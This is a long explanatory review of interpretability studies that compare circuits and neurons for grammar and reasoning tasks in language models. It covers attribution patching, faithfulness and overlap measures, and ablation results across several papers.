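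Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, applied the method in English, German, French and Hindi. The maths weights for different languages overlapped more than expected by chance, especially in the middle layers. As the researchers zeroed more of these weights, scores fell roughly in proportion, so a few critical outliers do not explain the effect. But in one model, zeroing a very small set raised the English maths score, mainly because the answers were better formatted.

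The researchers also made the maths weights slightly larger and examined the problems that the models then got right. The reasoning steps were mostly unchanged, and the improvement came from correcting arithmetic errors. These weights may therefore serve calculation more than reasoning. A counterpart to the multiple demand network would also have to matter for tasks such as reading computer code and inferring a rule from examples.

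## Comparing whole circuits for grammar and reasoning tasks

Ablation can show that certain units are necessary for a task, but not that they are sufficient. It can also miss parts that matter, because performance may collapse long before a researcher has disabled all of them. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Michael Hanna, Yonatan Belinkov and Sandro Pezzelle, who raised the outlier objection to the language localizer, therefore looked for circuits that are both necessary and sufficient. A circuit is a small part of a model's computation that can still do the task when everything outside it carries the wrong information. They found circuits for five tasks of formal competence and five of functional competence, and measured how similar the circuits were.

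### From one pair of sentences to a circuit

The researchers treat a model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the final scores. Each component reads the sum of what all the earlier ones have added to the residual stream, so the graph has an edge from each component to every later one. The researchers developed their method in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), which reports 32,491 edges even for GPT-2 small, a model with only 124 million parameters.

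In one task, the model chooses a verb to follow the clean input "The keys on the cabinet". The corrupted input is "The key on the cabinet". The metric *m* is the total probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs, so it should be high on the clean input and low on the corrupted one.

A researcher can measure an edge's effect exactly by applying activation patching to that connection alone, so that the receiver gets the sender's output from the corrupted input. The effect is the resulting drop in *m*. This takes a separate run for each edge, which is far too slow for a large model.

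Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all the edges at once. Replacing the sender's clean output *z* with its corrupted output *z*′ changes the receiver's input by exactly *z*′ − *z*, because that input is a sum. If *g* is the gradient, the rate at which *m* changes with each entry of the receiver's input, then

effect of the edge ≈ (*z*′ − *z*) · *g*

Suppose the vectors had only two entries, with *z* = (2, 0), *z*′ = (0, 1) and *g* = (0.1, 0.05). The difference *z*′ − *z* is (−2, 1), so corrupting this edge should change *m* by an estimated −2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.05 = −0.15. One run on each input gives all the outputs, and one backward pass, the calculation also used in training, gives all the gradients.

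The estimate assumes that the gradient is constant between the clean value and the corrupted one, which is often false. Suppose *m* depends on a single number *x* through the S-shaped curve *m* = tanh(*x*), which levels off near 1 and −1, and corruption moves *x* from 3 to −3. The true change in *m* is −1.99, but the formula gives −0.06 because the curve is almost flat at *x* = 3, so an edge that determines the answer would look irrelevant.

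Integrated gradients solve this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Hanna and his co-authors mix the vectors for "key" and "keys" in different proportions, run the model on each mixture, and use the average gradient in place of *g*. With five steps, the estimate in the example becomes −1.97.

These scores are still rough. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimates from a single gradient accounted for only 27% of the variation in the edges' true effects. Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that scores from averaged gradients correlated above 0.8 with the true effects on each of six tasks in GPT-2 small. Averaging did not make the sizes of individual estimates more reliable, but it was better at identifying the few most important edges. For verb agreement, circuits found with the single-gradient method could not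 do the task at all until they had about 1,000 edges.

### Testing whether a circuit is enough

After scoring the edges, the researchers rank them by the absolute size of their scores. Edges that work against the right answer therefore count as well, since they are part of how the model behaves. The researchers keep the top edges and run the model on "The keys on the cabinet" while every other edge carries its activity from "The key on the cabinet". The measure of success is faithfulness:

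*F* = (*m* with the circuit − *m* corrupted) / (*m* clean − *m* corrupted)

If *m* is 0.9 on the clean input, −0.8 on the corrupted one and 0.7 with only the circuit intact, then *F* = 1.5 / 1.7 = 0.88. A value of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully corrupted model, and 1 means it does as well as the intact one. Values can also be below 0 or above 1. For each task, the researchers chose the smallest set of top-ranked edges with an *F* of at least 0.85. Requiring an *F* of 1 would add many edges that have little effect.

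They describe circuits as both necessary and sufficient, but *F* measures only sufficiency. A model might have a backup route that would take over if the circuit failed, but the test would not reveal this route because the test corrupts it too.

Sufficiency also has a narrow meaning here, because the agreement circuit is only the part of the model that carries the difference between singular and plural. An edge that carries the same thing for "keys" as for "key" gets a score of zero, and corrupting it changes nothing. The rest of the model still processes an English phrase about a cabinet and can still predict that a verb is likely to come next. The circuit therefore need not contain everything the model uses to build a grammatical sentence, which is one reason to expect different grammatical tasks to have different circuits.

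The same method works for whole components and for smaller units. For a component, *g* is the rate at which *m* changes with the component's own output, whichever later components read it. For a single coordinate *i* of that output,

effect of coordinate *i* ≈ (*z*′ᵢ − *z*ᵢ) × *g*ᵢ

With the numbers above, the two coordinates would score −0.2 and 0.05 instead of a combined −0.15. Each coordinate is one entry in what a single attention head or MLP block adds to the residual stream. The paper calls these coordinates neurons, but they are not the MLP neurons that Han and colleagues study.

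### Ten tasks in five models

The researchers used 500 examples per task. The first five tasks in the table are formal and the other five functional.

| Task | Clean input | Expected answer | Corrupted input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are | "key" for "keys" |
| Gendered pronouns | The heroine went home because | she | "hero" for "heroine" |
| Negative polarity items | The customer that the managers liked has | never, not "ever" | "No customer" for "The customer" |
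| Hypernymy | Roses are a type of | flower | "Diamonds" for "Roses" |
| Wug test | First, there was one trult. Now there are two | trults | first two, now one |
| Indirect object identification | Mary and John went out. John gave a drink to | Mary | a third name for the second "John" |
| Entity tracking | The apple is in Box F, the computer in Box Q. Box F contains the | apple | a question about another box |
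| Colored objects | I see an orange textbook and a purple cup. What color is the textbook? | orange | other colors and another object |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18 | 43 to 99 | "1801" for "1842" |
| Country to capital | France, whose capital, | Paris | "Italy" for "France" |

They also ran the last task in reverse, from capital to country. The models were Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2 7B, Mistral-v0.3 7B and OLMo 7B, all base models without instruction tuning. Larger models would have needed too much memory and computation.

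All five models got at least 86% on every formal task. They were less consistent on the functional tasks. Llama-3 scored 55% on indirect objects, and OLMo scored 42% on entity tracking. A circuit is harder to interpret when the model often fails the task, because the circuit may partly capture the process that produces the mistakes.

### Three measures of similarity

Intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index, divides the number of edges two circuits share by the number that belong to at least one of them. If circuit A has 100 edges, circuit B has 400, and they share 60, the IoU is 60 / (100 + 400 − 60) = 0.14. A large difference in size keeps the IoU low. Even if B contained all of A, the IoU would be only 100 / 400 = 0.25.

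Recall is the share of one circuit that the other contains. Circuit B contains 60% of circuit A, but A contains only 15% of B. Recall is useful for checking whether a larger circuit contains a smaller one.

Cross-task faithfulness tests whether one circuit can do the other's task, regardless of how many edges they share. To test A on B's task, the researcher runs the model on B's sentences, keeps only A's edges clean, and calculates *F*. Suppose the metric for B's task is 0.8 on clean inputs, −0.6 on corrupted inputs and −0.5 when only A's edges are clean. Then *F* is 0.1 / 1.4 ≈ 0.07, so A is nearly useless for B's task. *F* can differ in the other direction, so B might still do well on A's task.

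The table gives the median for each kind of pair, averaged over the five models.

| Tasks compared | IoU | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal and one functional task | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

### Little overlap anywhere

The circuits are small, ranging from 0.71% of the model's edges for verb agreement to 3% for colored objects. Two random circuits with 2% of the edges each would have an IoU of about 0.01, so the observed overlaps are well above chance, but they are still low. Two circuits of equal size share about a quarter of their edges at an IoU of 0.15 and about a fifth at 0.11.

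The circuit for a formal task overlaps nearly as much with the circuit for a functional task as with the circuit for another formal task. A counterpart to the human language network should produce high overlap among formal tasks and almost none between formal and functional tasks. The low overlap among formal tasks is consistent with Kryvosheieva and colleagues' finding that different rules of grammar mostly use different units.

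The overlaps that stand out are between tasks with similar content. The two tasks about capitals have an IoU of 0.43. Indirect objects, colored objects and entity tracking, which all require keeping track of things in a short scene, average 0.27. The researchers also grouped tasks by their pattern of overlaps. Agreement, the Wug test and negative polarity items formed a group, but the next task to join them was greater-than, a functional task. Hypernymy joined the tasks about scenes.

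Since the functional tasks use English sentences, their circuits might each contain a grammar circuit, and IoU could hide this if the circuits differed in size. Recall is the right check for such nesting, and it showed little sign of it. Most other circuits contain much of the small circuits for agreement and gendered pronouns, but not much of the circuits for hypernymy and negative polarity items. The hypernymy circuit also covers many of the functional circuits better than they cover it, since large circuits tend to contain more of any other circuit.

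The researchers also tested two tasks without sentences. In Math, Llama-3 completed sums such as "25 + 3 =". They used only this model because it reads any number of up to three digits as one token, while some of the others split numbers into digits. In Echo, the models had to repeat the last of four random tokens after seeing two solved examples. The IoU between these tasks and the formal ones averaged 0.09, close to the 0.11 for functional tasks in English, so the use of English in both kinds of task does not fully explain the overlap between formal and functional circuits. The Math circuit also overlapped little with the greater-than circuit, although both tasks involve numbers.

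### The MLP backbone

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle identified the edges that appear in the circuit for every task. Nearly all of these edges run from one MLP block to another, although the models have many more attention heads than MLPs. Every circuit includes every MLP block in the model. The shared edges run through the whole depth of the model, so the researchers describe them as an "MLP backbone". They had considered that the shared part might instead be an early stage that assembles tokens into words for every task, much as the visual system serves all reading.

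Removing this shared backbone cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the median IoU fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. The researchers must also have removed edges that some circuits lack, perhaps all the edges that touch an MLP, because if every circuit shared the same half of its edges, any two would have an IoU of at least one third, well above the original median. IoU is a ratio, so it can stay almost the same when the number of shared edges drops by half or more, as long as the circuits shrink about as much. The researchers conclude that the backbone is the main source of the overlap, though not the only one.

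It is unclear what the backbone does. Other researchers have proposed that MLPs assemble tokens into words, store facts, or carry out steps specific to one task. The backbone may also perform many separate functions, since an MLP block contains thousands of neurons. Two tasks can use the same block, and even the same edge between blocks, without sharing any neurons.

### Circuits that can do each other's tasks

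The researchers got a different result when they grouped tasks by cross-task faithfulness, meaning by which circuits could do them. All five formal tasks formed one group. Greater-than, indirect objects, colored objects and entity tracking formed another, and the two tasks about capitals formed a third.

The split between formal and functional tasks is clear only in relative terms. A median of 0.11 means that a circuit for one formal task typically recovers 11% of the model's performance on another. That is more than the 1% to 5% between formal and functional tasks, but if the model had a real grammar system, circuits for formal tasks should recover much more of each other's performance.

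The separation is stronger in the circuits made of whole components or single coordinates. At the level of components, the circuits for verb agreement and negative polarity items can do each other's tasks fairly well, and also the Wug test and gendered pronouns. Circuits transfer better to tasks of their own type, whether formal or functional. These circuits are much bigger, though, averaging about a quarter of the model, because keeping one useful connection from a component means keeping all its connections. Their size makes them more likely to include what another task needs, so the higher scores are less impressive. But size alone can't explain the grouping, because it would not favour formal tasks over functional ones.

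Overlap among formal tasks was also low in these circuits. The researchers conclude that no single set of parts serves all the formal tasks, but that the formal circuits have similar capabilities. They tested only five tasks of each kind. Han and colleagues, who used 46 tasks and larger models, argue more firmly for separation.

### Overlap or faithfulness?

The two measures give different answers about whether formal tasks belong together, so the conclusion depends on which is more reliable. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle concede that overlap is closer to how neuroscientists compare the brain areas used for two tasks. They still prefer faithfulness, because overlap gives every edge the same weight. If two circuits of 100 edges share only ten, their IoU is 0.05, but those ten could account for most of the effect in both circuits. Weighting each edge by its effect would be better still, but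 the estimated effects are too inaccurate for that. In a pilot test, weighted measures gave almost the same value for every pair.

A 2024 study by Hanna and colleagues, which compared circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small, supports part of this argument. Overall, the overlap between two circuits predicted well whether they could do each other's tasks, with a correlation of 0.86 for shared components and 0.83 for shared edges. Intermediate levels of overlap were a poor predictor. The circuits for hypernymy and for naming a capital's country had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.58 in their components. The hypernymy circuit scored 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit scored only 0.2 on hypernymy, probably in part because the hypernymy circuit was much larger. Some edges also matter far more than others. The connection from the input to the first MLP is often essential, and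 a circuit without it can fail however many other edges it shares.

Low cross-task faithfulness doesn't establish that two tasks have separate machinery, because a circuit works as a chain. Suppose that in verb agreement, one attention head detects that "keys" is plural and an MLP then raises the probability of "are". If the Wug test used a different head but the same MLP, each circuit would lack the first step of the other's task. Both would score about zero on the other's task, although the model reuses half of the mechanism.

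A high score can also mislead, because it doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed examples of addition and entity tracking and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two tasks appear to use different mechanisms, since the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity tracking and the entity-tracking circuit scored 0.12 on addition. But the circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity tracking, as well as or better than the circuits made for each task. It contained both mechanisms. Of its edges, 15% were shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-tracking circuit, and 28% with both. Likewise, a large formal circuit could do well on several formal tasks because it contains a separate mechanism for each.

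Rai and colleagues also show how much circuits can vary within one task. They wrote versions of the same task that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of versions across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other version about as well as that version's own circuit. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list scored 0.93 on the first item but 0.27 on the eighth. Since a circuit can fail when the item's position changes, a grammar circuit's failure on a different rule is weak evidence that the two rules belong to different systems.

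In their results, two versions of the same task typically had an IoU of about 0.5. They always kept the top 5% of edges, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but 0.11 is probably much lower than the overlap would be if a model handled two tasks in the same way.

Some of the shortfall may still be noise. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in three small models, using 100 random resamples of the data for each. The circuits changed considerably between resamples and when the researchers changed settings such as how they averaged scores. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem with the integrated-gradients method and finds different circuits for different sentence templates. Two searches for the same circuit would therefore produce results with an IoU below 1.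 The obvious check is to find each circuit twice, from separate halves of the examples, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did with their units. Without it, the difference between the medians, 0.15 for formal pairs and 0.11 for mixed pairs, is too small to mean much.

The choice of tasks could also produce groups like these. In the indirect-object, entity-tracking and colored-objects tasks, the answer is a word that already appears in the text, so a circuit that finds and copies the right word could transfer among all three. Verb agreement and the Wug test both depend on whether something is singular or plural. Transfer within each group may come from these shared operations rather than from a general division between language and thought. Greater-than doesn't fit this explanation, because it requires no copying but is still grouped with the functional tasks.

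The researchers also compare cross-task faithfulness to experiments in which people do two tasks at once. If doing both hurts performance, the tasks probably compete for the same resources. The parallel is loose, because nothing competes when a researcher runs one circuit on one task. Disabling the circuit for verb agreement and then testing the model on sums and other grammar rules would be closer to the evidence from patients. The faithfulness test keeps the circuit and corrupts the rest, so it doesn't show what a model could still do without its grammar circuits.

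### Sums in digits and in words

Formal and functional tasks require different abilities, but they also differ in other ways, such as vocabulary and the form of the answer. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used the same method with tighter controls on five models of about 2 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models arithmetic problems in digits, such as 2 * 1 + 3, and in words, such as "two times one plus three". In other tasks, the models converted a problem between digits and words without solving it.

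The circuits for sums in digits and in words were relatively similar, and both could do much the same tasks. The circuits for calculating a sum and for spelling it out were less alike, even though the input expression was the same. The task therefore mattered more than the symbols in the input. The arithmetic circuits had little overlap with those for verb agreement, gendered pronouns and hypernymy, and neither group did well on the other's tasks.

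As in the earlier study, the separation was clearer in cross-task faithfulness than in IoU. It also held when Kisako and colleagues varied the size of the circuits, though some details changed. With 2.5% of the edges, the circuit for spelling out sums in Llama-3.1-8B could also do some arithmetic. The researchers suspect that it contained edges it did not need for spelling, because this kind of transfer shrank when they kept only enough edges to reach a faithfulness of 0.85.

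The models also differed from one another. For each model, the researchers divided the ten tasks into two groups according to which tasks each circuit could do. Agreement between the models' groupings averaged 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, but was only 0.29 for one pair of models.

The most demanding comparison tested whether models use one general mechanism to group the parts of both sums and sentences. To work out 6 + 2 * 5, a person first has to group 2 * 5, much as a reader of "many students study" groups "many" with "students". Kisako and colleagues had the models identify which part of a sum to calculate first and which word heads the innermost phrase of a short sentence. The models did well on both tasks, except for Gemma-2-2B, which got 61% on the sums. However, the circuit for one task could not perform the other.

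This may reflect how models do arithmetic more than how they process grammar. The circuit for finding the first step of a sum was also a poor match for the circuit that calculates the answer. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on memory and a collection of shortcuts instead of working through a sum step by step. If so, the comparison doesn't show whether a model that did work step by step would use the same circuit for sums and sentences.

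## Forty-six tasks in six larger models

Han and colleagues found a much clearer division between language and reasoning in larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They compared single MLP neurons instead of connections between whole components, and used 46 tasks instead of ten. They split reasoning into three domains because people use different brain networks to solve formal problems, understand one another and predict how objects will behave.

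### The tasks

Each task has 204 to 2,664 minimal pairs. The table shows one pair from each domain, with formal reasoning divided into its three kinds.

| Domain | Number of tasks | Original input | Answer | Alternative input | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | The actresses | stand | The actress | stands |
| Formal: arithmetic | 9 | 132 − 129 = | 3 | 130 − 129 = | 1 |
| Formal: logic | 4 | U or W. Not U. Which is right? | W | the same, but "Which is wrong?" | not W |
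| Formal: code and algorithms | 7 | a Python list of fruits, item 4 | apple | the same list, item 1 | banana |
| Physical | 9 | a hollow rubber duck dropped in the bath | floats | a heavy iron chain dropped in a pool | sinks |
| Social | 9 | Ali lauded Wei in front of the class | Wei feels proud | Ali shamed Wei in front of the class | Wei feels ashamed |

Three of the language tasks test agreement between a noun and a word such as "this" or "those", and a fourth tests agreement between subject and verb. The other four cover reflexive pronouns ("Katherine can't help herself"), negative polarity items, singular and plural forms of invented words, and category names, as in "sapphires, and other gems". Six of the eight come from the BLiMP benchmark.

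The arithmetic tasks use two or three numbers, in digits or spelled out, and one task requires solving a linear equation. The logic tasks also come in words and in symbols. In most of the code tasks, the model predicts what a short Python function returns.

Seven of the physical tasks are about an outcome, such as whether something bounces or breaks, or melts or freezes. The models did poorly on these without examples, so each prompt begins with two solved ones. The other two are about which of two objects suits a situation, such as whether a bottle or a brick is easier to stack. Three of the social tasks are about emotions. The others cover beliefs, goals, helping versus coercing, who is whose boss, and whether an act is appropriate or moral. None of the nine social tasks is a false-belief story like those in the theory-of-mind localizer.

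Han and colleagues sorted the tasks by brain network, using neuroscientists' general knowledge of each network, and they acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tested in a scanner. Logic is a doubtful fit for the multiple demand network, where they group it with arithmetic and code, because Kean and colleagues found that syllogisms engage a different set of areas.

The six models are Mistral-Small (24 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (32 and 72 billion), OLMo-2 (32 billion), Llama-3.1 (70 billion) and Mistral-Large (123 billion). All are instruction-tuned, and the newest dates from March 2025, so they are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. A model got credit for a pair only if it preferred the right answer for both versions, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers left a task out of a model's results if the model scored below 60% on it. All six models passed a shared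 set of 29 tasks, and OLMo-2 passed the fewest overall, with 35. Only Qwen2.5-72B passed all 46, including multiplying and dividing three numbers spelled out in words.

### Neurons that matter just before the answer

The researchers scored neurons by attribution patching, using one gradient rather than an average over several points, so they may have missed some neurons whose effect levels off. For each task they kept the top 0.1% of neurons (1,311 in Mistral-Small and 2,523 in Mistral-Large), considering only those that push the model towards the right answer.

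They scored neurons only at the last token before the answer. This excludes a neuron that responds to a plural subject several words before the verb, but can include a later neuron that uses this information. They also left out attention heads. The selected neurons are therefore a sample of the components involved in each task, taken from the final stage of processing.

A neuron with the same activity on both inputs scores zero, as an edge of a circuit does. This matters for three of the four logic tasks, where the premises stay the same and only the question changes from "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?". The model has to draw the same conclusion either way, so a neuron that represents the conclusion need not change. The method therefore mainly finds neurons that combine the conclusion with the wording of the question. The same is true of the two physical tasks about pairs of objects,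 where "easier" becomes "harder", and of the sorting task, where "ascending" becomes "descending".

### Overlap within and between domains

Two tasks from the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. The measure is again intersection over union, which makes the overlap look smaller than many readers would expect. If two sets of equal size have an overlap of *J*, the share of neurons they have in common is

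2*J* / (1 + *J*)

Han and colleagues do not make this conversion, but it follows from the definition. Two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their neurons, and two tasks in different domains share about 6%. Random sets of this size would share 0.1%, an overlap of about 0.05%. In Llama-3.1-70B, where each set has 2,294 neurons, two tasks share about 480 if they come from the same domain and about 150 if they don't, while two random sets would share about two. The domains are therefore far from fully separate, since the overlap between them is about 60 times what chance would produce.

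Most of the pairs behind the 12.9% are formal. Twenty formal tasks make 190 pairs, while the other three domains together make only 100. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the average only to about 11.4%, though, and every domain shows the pattern:

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% |
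| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% |

Language is the most distinct domain. Its tasks share very few neurons with tasks in other domains, though they also share fewer with one another than formal or physical tasks do. Overlap is greater within domains than between them in all six models, and this separation does not clearly grow with model size. The ratio of within-domain to between-domain overlap is 3.5 in the smallest model, 5.9 in OLMo-2 and 4.3 in the largest. The same pairs of tasks also tend to share more neurons across models, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.70 between two models' overlaps.

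The researchers also checked whether the four domains would emerge from the overlaps alone. They linked each task to the five tasks it overlapped with most and used a clustering algorithm to sort all the tasks into four groups. They compared these groups with the domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. The index was 0.78, so the match was close but not exact. The algorithm had to produce four groups, however, so the result does not show that the tasks naturally fall into four.

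This division is stronger than the one Hanna and his co-authors found, and several differences between the studies could explain why. For example, tasks can share a connection between MLP blocks without sharing neurons, so the "MLP backbone" could easily contain the separate sets that Han and colleagues found.

The choice of tasks probably contributes too. The ten tasks in the earlier study were deliberately varied, but many of the 46 are closely related. Five of the eight language tasks depend on whether something is singular or plural, and the reflexive pronoun task tests agreement in gender. Agreement rules also shared the most units in Kryvosheieva and colleagues' study, so an overlap of 9.9% could come largely from units that handle grammatical number. To test for a language system, the researchers would have to report the overlap between tasks such as category names and subject-verb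 agreement, which an average over the whole domain does not show.

### Same layers, different neurons

The neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same layers, from the middle of the model to near its end, but each domain had mostly different neurons. Disabling whole layers would therefore not reveal the division. Only the language neurons were also common in early layers. Han and colleagues suggest that a model first works out the structure of its input and then passes the result to later neurons for reasoning.

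Language neurons may appear in earlier layers than arithmetic neurons simply because of where the two versions of each prompt differ. In "Grace noticed those" and "The actresses", the last word before the answer differs between the versions, so neurons in the first layers can respond to the difference immediately. In a sum, the last token is an equals sign in both versions, so no neuron's activation there can differ until attention has brought in information about the numbers. Language neurons would therefore appear earlier even if the model had no separate stage for working out sentence structure. Comparing the agreement tasks that put another word before the answer, as in "these bad dishes", with those that do not would help to settle this.

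### Disabling neurons for one task and testing another

The researchers next tested whether the selected neurons affect what the models do. They took the neurons selected for one task, the source, and overwrote their values while the model ran a second task, the target. For instance, they could select neurons using determiner-noun agreement, then run the model on "The actresses" with those neurons set to the values they have on "The actress". If the two tasks depend on the same neurons, the model should start to predict "stands" rather than "stand". They never tested a set of neurons on the task used to select it, which avoids the circularity that Saxe and colleagues warned about.

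This gives 2,070 combinations of source and target. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when source and target came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The 25.9-point average again mostly reflects formal reasoning, and would be about 19 if each domain had equal weight. The table shows the losses by domain, in percentage points.

| Domain | Loss on its other tasks from its own neurons | Loss in other domains from its neurons | Loss on its tasks from other domains' neurons |
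|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Overwriting language neurons impaired other language tasks but left reasoning almost intact, while overwriting reasoning neurons impaired reasoning but left language almost intact. For language, this is the double dissociation that AlKhamissi and colleagues could not show.

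The design also deals with the outlier objection better than a comparison with random neurons does. Each set of neurons has a large effect on some tasks, so it serves as a control for the others. If the language neurons were merely a few outliers that the whole model depends on, overwriting them would have ruined arithmetic too.

Social reasoning is the exception. Disabling its neurons harmed social tasks more than other tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.074). The harm to social tasks also did not differ significantly between disabling social neurons and disabling other domains' neurons (*p* = 0.146). The overlap among social tasks was significant. With only nine tasks, the test may be too weak to detect a modest effect. Attempts to locate theory of mind with localizers were also the least successful, although they tested false beliefs, while the social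 tasks here mostly concern emotions, relationships and norms.

### Misleading a neuron or removing it

Counterfactual values do more damage than averages or zeros because they push a model towards the wrong answer. The table gives the full comparison for Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell gives the average loss in percentage points, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains.

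| Domain of the neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The losses within a domain shrink by more than half in every case, and those for physical and social reasoning become very small. When the neurons stop sending a misleading signal, the model can mostly do the tasks without them, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information. Varley and colleagues' patients with severe aphasia, by contrast, could not tell who had killed whom. The 25.9-point average is a better measure of how strongly these neurons can affect an answer than of how much the model depends on them.

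Zero and mean ablation also address a limitation of the main experiment, which used counterfactual ablation. The problems 132 − 129 and 130 − 129 have the same grammatical form, so a neuron that processes only grammar should have nearly the same activity on both. Replacing one value with the other then has almost no effect, even if the model needs that neuron to read the problem. The near-zero effect of language neurons on arithmetic is therefore partly due to the method. Zero and mean ablation overwrite a neuron's activity whether or not it differs between the two problems, and applying them to language neurons still lowered scores in the other domains by less than one point. Zeroing neurons from other domains lowered scores on language tasks by 0.3 points.

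These figures are better evidence on whether language and reasoning are separable. They support separability, but the effects are modest and come from a single model.

### A rubber band left in a hot car

All these tests score a model on the probability of a given answer. To see how the damage affects free writing, Han and colleagues zeroed either the language neurons or the physical reasoning neurons in Qwen2.5-32B. They then asked the model to compare two identical rubber bands, one of which had spent several days in a hot car.

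Without the language neurons, the model still concluded that the heated band would pull back more weakly and not fully return to its original length, but it made grammatical errors and malformed words, such as "entangment". Without the physical reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical English but reached wrong conclusions, such as that the heated band would return closer to its original length.

In AlKhamissi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, models without their language-selective units wrote gibberish. Faulty sentences with sound content are much closer to what we would expect from a model with a separate language system. But this result comes from one question put to one model. To make the errors visible in a single answer, the researchers also had to zero the top 5% of neurons for each domain, fifty times the share they used elsewhere.

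### The division weakens as the sets grow

The researchers' checks show that the choice of 0.1% matters. The overlaps in the next table are averages over all six models. The losses come from counterfactual ablation in Qwen2.5-32B, with each domain weighted equally.

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Loss, same domain | Loss, different domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
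| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

The ratio of within-domain to between-domain overlap falls from 5.4 with the smallest sets to 1.4 with the largest. Han and colleagues say this is because larger sets include less specialized neurons and overlap more by chance. Chance explains a small part of the fall, since two random sets of 5% would have an overlap of 2.6%, and subtracting this from both overlaps raises the ratio only to about 1.5. With sets of this size, two tasks from the same domain share about 25% of their neurons and two from different domains about 19%.

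The models seem to have a small number of specialized neurons with strong effects, and many more with weaker effects that serve several domains. The weaker ones still matter, since overwriting the top 5% of neurons for one domain lowers scores in the others by 16.6 points. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar mixture. It compares the top 0.5% of neurons for seven tasks and finds a relatively large group that is influential in all seven. In some models, neurons specific to one task became apparent only after this shared group was removed.

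Whether a model counts as modular thus depends partly on where a researcher draws the line.

### Topics, templates and answer words

Two tasks in the same domain could share neurons because their prompts are about similar things, rather than because the model solves them in similar ways. Physical problems mention objects and materials, for example, and social ones mention people and feelings.

To check, the researchers reran the clustering with four measures of prompt similarity in place of the neuron overlaps. TF-IDF counts shared words, giving more weight to rare ones. GloVe and SBERT represent the meanings of words and of whole sentences as vectors. The fourth measure uses the vectors that Qwen2.5-32B assigns to its input tokens before any processing. The second column shows how well the resulting clusters match the four domains. The third shows, in standard deviations, how much more two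 tasks from the same domain overlap than two from different domains, after a regression has accounted for that kind of similarity.

| Measure | Match with the four domains (adjusted Rand index) | Remaining effect of sharing a domain |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 | – |
| SBERT | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| GloVe | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| TF-IDF | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-32B input vectors | 0.04 | 0.42 |

None of the measures recovers the domains as well as the neurons do, and the remaining effect is statistically significant in every case, so shared vocabulary is not the main explanation. With SBERT, however, the remaining effect is only about a third of what it is with the other measures, so much of the division correlates with similarity in the prompts' meaning. This correlation doesn't rule out a real division, because problems that need the same kind of reasoning usually have similar meanings, but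 it leaves a smaller effect that only shared reasoning could explain.

All four measures compare the tasks' prompts but not their answers. Most of the selected neurons lie in the later part of the model, just before it produces a word, and some may only make a certain kind of word more likely. Nearly all the arithmetic tasks and several of the code tasks end in a number, and the determiner-noun tasks all end in a choice between a singular and a plural noun. Neurons that promote numbers or plural nouns would be shared within these domains and rarely used outside them, whether or not the tasks in each domain have anything else in common.

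The best evidence against this explanation comes from arithmetic. Han and colleagues report that sums in digits and sums in words use the same neurons, although one kind ends in "3" and the other in a phrase such as "eight hundred and eleven". Kisako and colleagues found that the two kinds also share circuits in smaller models. There is no such comparison for physical and social reasoning.

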